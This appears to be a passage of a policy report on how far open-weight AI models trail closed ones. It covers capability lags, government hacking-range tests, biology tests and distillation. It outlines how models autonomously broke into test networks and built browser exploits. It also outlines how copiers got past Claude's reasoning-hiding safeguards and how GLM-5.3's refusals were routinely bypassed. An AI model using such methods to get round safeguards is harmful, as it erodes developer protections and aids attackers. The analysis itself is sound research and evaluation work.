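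Even so, eight to ten months is a serious estimate, and four to six is probably too low for work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Closed developers see more varied use of their models and have less need to impress people with test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

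All of these figures also leave out the time before public release, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 218 days for GPT-4.

### From months to task length

Buyers and rivals cannot tell from a lag in months how much more the leader's model can do. One way to convert the lag into a difference in ability is to compare the models' time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes how it measures them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however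 long the model itself takes.

If the leader's horizon doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With the same lag, the ratio becomes 2.3.

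The table gives the ratio for several lags. The seven-month column uses METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the nine-month row uses the middle of the range for private benchmarks.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

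If followers stayed 4.4 months behind while the doubling time for task length fell from 7 months to 3.6, a chart of the lag would be flat, but the leader's horizon would rise from 1.5 times the follower's to 2.3 times. Even at a constant ratio, the difference in hours grows as horizons lengthen. At a ratio of 2.3, a leader with a one-hour horizon is 34 minutes ahead, and one with a 20-hour horizon is more than 11 hours ahead.

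The formula uses only a lag and a doubling time, not the horizons themselves, which METR (2026) says are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time would move the formula's ratio from 2.3 to between 2.2 and 2.6.

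The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would raise the ratio for a 4.4-month lag to 2.8.

The weakest part of the conversion is the assumption that open models follow the same path as closed ones. Mozilla estimated that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, open models are slowly falling further behind. METR's log up to May 2026 includes only a handful of open-weight models, the latest from November 2025, so there isn't enough data to tell whether open models are catching up or falling behind.

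An hour of benchmark work also differs from an hour of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies, at an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations. If horizons on real work double more slowly, a given lag means a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

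### Whether the gap is narrowing

People who estimated the lag in 2024 generally put it at about a year, which was reasonable at the time. According to Epoch, an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, then matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch's index, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI's o1 models reopened it in September.

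Cloutier and colleagues think this cycle is typical and that a continuous trend line is the wrong way to view the record. They divide it into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, most of which they ran themselves. A closed laboratory starts each era with a new kind of model, and other laboratories work out how to copy it.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era. In the first era, about training larger models, Llama 2 scored 39.9 on their scale against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, about reasoning, an updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, about agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

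Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the lag is measured against the first closed model of each era, which its makers have usually improved on by the time an open model matches it. By the same authors' figures, the leading laboratories released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open models therefore matched the first closed model after about two further closed releases in the reasoning era, and after three or four in the agent era. Open models have not clearly gained ground, though each closed release may be a smaller step than before.

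The other evidence for narrowing comes mostly from the Intelligence Index, on which the lag in yaroslavvb's series fell from 9.8 months at the end of 2024 to between 2.2 and 3.4 months in 2026. The starting figure is doubtful for the reasons given above, and Dborin's breakdown suggests that coding accounts for much of the improvement. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

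Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. If so, the rise in Epoch's average gap from 7 index points in one study to 8 in the next is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

The record since mid-2024 fits a roughly steady lag better than a narrowing or widening one. On public tests, the lag has mostly been three to six months, with large swings around individual releases. Open models have gained ground in coding and may have lost some on private tests. The gap in ability has probably widened, at least for software tasks, because the frontier now moves faster. Epoch AI found this acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. It is less clear whether progress on other kinds of work has sped up.

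These are all calendar lags. For a competitor who wants what the leader has today, catch-up time matters more. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated it for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched that April. Extending Moonshot's trend on the ECI gave a wait of 8.6 months after the launch, and extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave 11. By 4 November, seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview and just under five after the release of Fable 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Since scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, open models seem to have caught up somewhat sooner than scaling01 expected, though the two indices differ too much for a clean test.

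## Controlled tests of hacking and biological capability

A few months' lead in hacking ability could give the holder lasting power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks. They test closed models without the public versions' outer safeguards, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a refusal.

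In 2026 the best open-weight models did about as well on these tasks as closed models four to seven months older. But by December OpenAI had models that could break into a well-secured test network on their own, and the best open-weight model could not.

### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI uses two kinds of test. In the first, a model gets short tasks that each call for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The July 2026 comparison used 70 of them. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

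The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated company network that security experts build, usually with planted weaknesses. The model must complete a chain of steps to reach its goal without human help. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and reports the average number of steps completed.

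The strongest open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

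The narrowing is less certain than it appears from those numbers. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how similar the two comparisons were. The other open model in the July report, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

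CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses different tests and also places GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. It combines benchmark scores with a statistical model like the one behind Epoch's index.

Older scores from CAISI show why it helps to combine benchmarks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench, by 49.5 per cent to 46.9, but was 24 points behind it on CVE-Bench. DeepSeek's models had improved on Cybench from 17 per cent with R1 to 40 per cent with V3.1, level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but GPT-5 scored 73.5.

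### After the jump of April 2026

AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These were among the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones.

In July CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times.

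The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where models get a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Chrome and have to build the most powerful attack they can. There are 41 flaws, and models earn partial credit for intermediate results. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with the 41 per cent that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, but it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Partial credit can therefore make a weaker model look close to the leaders when it still cannot carry out the most serious attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, similarly found that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions on the company's harder set of problems.

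Four publicly released closed models finished The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did. Competition among closed developers therefore ended the first model's monopoly on this ability before an open-weight model could.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it on three new ranges with an Anthropic model from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

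- On a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections, Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a harder version, which the models had to enter from outside, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though it reached step 21.
- On the hardest range, called Zero Energy, each model failed all 12 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7 and 65 per cent, and two in ten with a rate between 3 and 56. Both models failed on the third range, so that result doesn't distinguish them either. Still, Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI's conclusion that the gap had "broadly held" seems right.

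Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at that point. It scored 160 on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

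Epoch and AISI disagree less than they seem to, because AISI measures the lag when an open model is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when equally capable closed models were four or five months old. By late October those closed models were six or seven months old, and GLM-5.3 was still the best open model in Epoch's comparison.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
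|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, in October |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

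### A network that only the leaders could enter

Zero Energy differs from the other ranges because its builders planned no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest large models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A mistake in the setup had given the model a head start, so it might take longer or sometimes fail on a corrected network.

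The difference from Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to be luck. A model with a one in five chance of success on each attempt would fail 12 times in a row only about 7 per cent of the time, so Kimi might conceivably manage Zero Energy occasionally, but nowhere near every time.

This is the closest thing to an exclusive capability in the test results. GPT-6 Astra was already out in October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. An open model had caught up with June's closed models, but OpenAI could still do something that nobody could do with open weights. AISI has not yet tested other companies' latest models on Zero Energy, so OpenAI may not have been alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are tied at 171 on Epoch's hacking index. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027.

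Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows what a developer can do with such a lead. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company at first gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They judge that comparably dangerous open models had arrived by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic and have an interest in presenting the restricted release as a success, but the head start was real. A company or government with other aims could have kept the list for itself.

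### The Firefox study

Epoch AI tested whether a trailing model can do serious damage, which a ranking of models doesn't measure. The test used Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before the corrected version reaches users. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the fix yet.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers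 reported it.

The $1,000 covers one more attack by someone who already has a working setup. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. The researchers say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person would struggle to pay for that preparation. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, without success. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better instructions or a stronger open model.

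The study includes no results for closed models on the same attacks, so it can't be used to measure how far open models lag behind them. It does show that a trailing model is good enough for some purposes. An attacker only has to finish before the update reaches users, and GLM-5.3 was fast enough to do this on every version. Nobody has a monopoly on attacks of this kind, though a better model might carry them out more cheaply or against more programs.

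### Why the hacking lag differs from the general lag

Open-weight models can lag closed ones by less or more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old closed model in overall ability and with a four-month-old one in hacking. Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on many general benchmarks but was far behind them at building attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who trained a model on Claude's answers would get few examples of it. The idea is plausible but unproven, and it does not explain why GLM-5.2 was relatively good at hacking. A developer could also deliberately weaken a model's hacking ability by leaving cyberattack material out of its training data.

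AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, but tokens for open models cost much less. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. Repetition doesn't help a model that cannot do the task at all, but if a model succeeds once in ten attempts, 12 independent attempts have a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the most reliable closed model.

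Results also depend on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working through a long task. AISI used the same scaffolding for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. In July, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Someone who has the weights can also train the model specifically for hacking.

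These tests differ from ordinary use mainly in their lack of safeguards. The developer and its chosen partners have the closed model without its outer safeguards, while the public gets a more restricted version. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on the protected Claude models. An open model may therefore be the most useful hacking model available to people without privileged access, including small security teams and criminals, even though it trails the closed frontier by months.

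### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The three new ranges also have no cloud services, which many real companies rely on. CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. That success does not show that it could attack a bank or a ministry.

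Because the tests had no defenders, they probably overstate the abilities of trailing models. Each attempt gives the target's staff a chance to notice the attack, so a model that needs 12 attempts is more likely to be caught than one that succeeds on the first. The leader's advantage against an alert opponent may therefore be larger than the difference in success rates suggests.

In another way, the ranges understate how useful trailing models are to criminals. A simulated network is a single fixed target, but a criminal can try thousands of companies and rob the least protected. A mediocre model is therefore dangerous to the public, even if it gives its user no power over a particular well-defended rival.

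Besides chips, a real operation needs people to choose targets and use what the model steals. Large states and companies already have both.

The most useful test for the question of monopoly would have the leader's model attack a network that a trailing model was defending. The ranges measure only attack, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. The results therefore show how soon others can do what the leader did some months ago, but not whether those others could protect themselves from what it can do now.

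### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and American models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them and in more detail. But the test scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct, so a model could score well with detailed but wrong answers.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a TechCrunch report on tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. In those tests, GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of the dangerous requests. The tests do compare ability, but this account of them is third-hand and gives no separate figure for biology.

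OpenAI tried a more demanding approach with gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model to be harmful to see how dangerous someone else could make it. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 across the company's internal tests. On biology benchmarks, it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. Those models are now several generations old.

None of this supports an estimate for biology like AISI's four to seven months for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Biology is also harder to test, because checking whether a model's biological advice works would take people and a laboratory, while a computer can confirm within hours that a model has broken into a network.

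Ordinary science benchmarks roughly show how much open and closed models differ in knowledge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93 per cent on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On olympiad problems in the same subjects, they scored 75 and 83 per cent. Open models evidently know most of the science that closed models know, but these questions do not measure how well a model can guide someone through dangerous laboratory work.

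## Experiments and detection records on how followers catch up

How far open-weight models lag may depend on what the leading developers do. If open-weight developers keep up by training on the answers of closed models, a closed developer that managed to stop them could lengthen its lead and remove open weights as a check on monopoly.

The evidence suggests that copying saves followers some months. But followers also do a great deal of their own research, and they may depend on American chips even more than on American models. A leader can easily prevent copying if it is willing to keep its best model to itself, but it has trouble doing so if it wants to sell that model to everybody.

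### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that learns by distillation the student, and the model it learns from the teacher. Interconnects traces the word "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the next text fragment i a probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

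L = −Σ p_i ln q_i

averaged over every position in the training text. (The original method also evens out both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely fragments count for more.)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 70 per cent, "bed" 20 and "roof" 10. A student that gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a loss of 0.89. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. One unfinished sentence therefore teaches the student how likely "bed" and "roof" are, as well as which word is most likely.

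If the student trains on written answers instead, each example contains only the fragment that the teacher produced. If that was "sofa", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the example contains nothing about beds or roofs. Over many answers, the teacher will sometimes produce the other two, and the average loss comes to the same 0.89. The student can therefore learn much the same thing from written answers, but it needs far more examples.

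Training on reasoning uses the same loss as training on answers, and only the text differs. Many models write out long working before they answer a hard question, and the answer may be a single number. A student model that trains on the working gets an example of every step.

A customer of a closed service can collect its written answers, though the terms of service usually forbid using them to build a competitor. Customers cannot train a student model to match the closed model's probabilities, according to Interconnects, because the services do not expose the necessary information. The services also try to hide their models' reasoning. Google at first showed customers Gemini's reasoning but soon stopped, probably for fear of distillation. Customers can also have the closed model grade a student model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by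 trial and error.

Anyone with a model's weights can use all of these methods on it, so an open-weight follower is easier to copy than the leader it follows.

### What the experiments found

Early attempts to catch up by imitation had discouraging results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human graders at first rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, a model with 13 billion weights barely improved when the researchers increased the imitation data from 25 million tokens to 150 million. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its ability, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

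DeepSeek got much better results in its 2025 paper on R1, its first well-known reasoning model. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions with four answer choices each.

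| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion model by large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples, and it scored only 47 per cent on AIME. For a model of that size, copying a strong teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning. But copying has limits, since the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

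The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. DeepSeek's student models started from better base models and trained on about 4 billion tokens, much of it reasoning. The examples also covered mathematics heavily, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation works when the examples cover a subject heavily.

How much distillation helps a large model already near the frontier matters more for the question of monopoly. Nobody has published a controlled experiment on this, so Epoch AI estimates it from indirect evidence. Judging by the scores of the models distilled from R1, distillation cuts the computing needed severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, a suspiciously large gap between the two benchmarks. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its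 recipe. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing needed to give a model broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Many followers would need a larger reduction to catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open models, combined.

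Interconnects is more skeptical. It accepts that distillation can help a developer catch up quickly in an area where it has no training process of its own, but does not consider it crucial to the abilities of Chinese models. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and another model's attempts cannot replace them.

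### What closed developers detected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Seven months later, it reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
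|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so most of the others went through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell access. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

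These amounts are large enough to matter. Interconnects estimated that the exchanges reported in February contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and noted that Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. Most of Z.ai's exchanges over one ten-day period were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering and research work. Anthropic reports that distillation gave significant improvements with fewer exchanges in its own experiments, but gives no figures.

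Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This could not happen to someone who ran the published weights independently, which is a good reason to trust tests on independent hosts more than tests on a developer's own service.

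US agencies make the strongest claim about how much distillation matters. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes it as the core of development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 and used the results to train V3 and R1.

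In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly found, in a joint report, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. They recommended penalties for extraction. In the foreword, the two chairmen credit federal investigations with uncovering the proxy networks. The committees themselves requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which are better placed to explain why companies use Chinese models than how those models were trained.

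The disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. They are good evidence that copying is widespread, but weak evidence of how far behind these developers would be without it. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it supports restrictions on chip exports. Its February report cites distillation to argue that China's rapid progress does not show that the restrictions have failed.

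### Defences, and where the copying goes next

Anthropic's first defences were programs that look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical requests from coordinated accounts. It also began sharing its findings with other laboratories and checking the identity of some customers more strictly. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the proxy services replace them. Alibaba quickly moved to another group of accounts when Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 that it was using.

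Later defences make the answers less useful. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference that lets Anthropic's system find the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek bypassed this by saving the reference, opening a new conversation, and persuading Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning. Another developer asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, a common step in such methods.

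Some safeguards against distillation seem to be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens when copying gets harder, though it comes from one anonymous source and other causes contributed to the delay.

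As long as several companies sell models of similar strength, copiers hindered by one company's safeguards can switch to the least protected model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards made the results poor. Z.ai employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

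According to Interconnects, fully restricting distillation is almost impossible while anyone can buy access to a model. A developer could offer its best model only inside its own products, but Interconnects predicts that no leading laboratory will stop selling direct access soon.

### The Chinese replies and the evidence for independent work

*PC Gamer* reported in April that China's embassy in Washington had called the White House's accusations "pure slander". DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train its base model contained text from those models. The American agencies' account of R1 contradicts DeepSeek's, and outsiders cannot check either.

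In July, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gave a different reason for doubt: DeepSeek made some of China's strongest models despite having far fewer detected exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. The September figures weaken this argument considerably, since Anthropic then counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks as in its whole February report. But DeepSeek released R1 well before either campaign, so neither count can explain that model.

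Sokhansanj's other point, that American companies copy each other too, has better support. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this. If everyone distils, the practice explains less of the difference between followers and leaders.

There is also direct evidence of original work. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with inventing multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs during inference, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing and scores several answers to the same question against each other. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, in November. The company compares its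 performance to that of models three or four times the size and attributes it to a new design.

Most likely, then, these companies are competent developers who also copy, and copying helps them most with skills they have not yet learned to train on their own. This would explain why nearly all the campaigns Anthropic describes involved agent tasks and coding, where Claude was unusually good.

### Research, people and data

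Followers can also learn from what leaders publish, or even from the news that something is possible. A small academic team built a rival to Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of how it worked. Their version scored 80 on the standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

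Epoch AI doubts that this kind of learning can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Open and closed developers learn from each other, but closed developers can do so more easily because open developers publish more. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working.

Hiring probably favours the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

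Training data gets cheaper with time. Interconnects describes how leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments (simulated workplaces and problems for a model to practise on), and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. This helps followers catch up without using another laboratory's model, but they have to wait for the leaders to pay first.

### Chips

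A follower needs chips to train its models, run experiments and process the data it has collected. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but until recently Chinese companies could legally rent them in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was investigating such rentals after Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe in early November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

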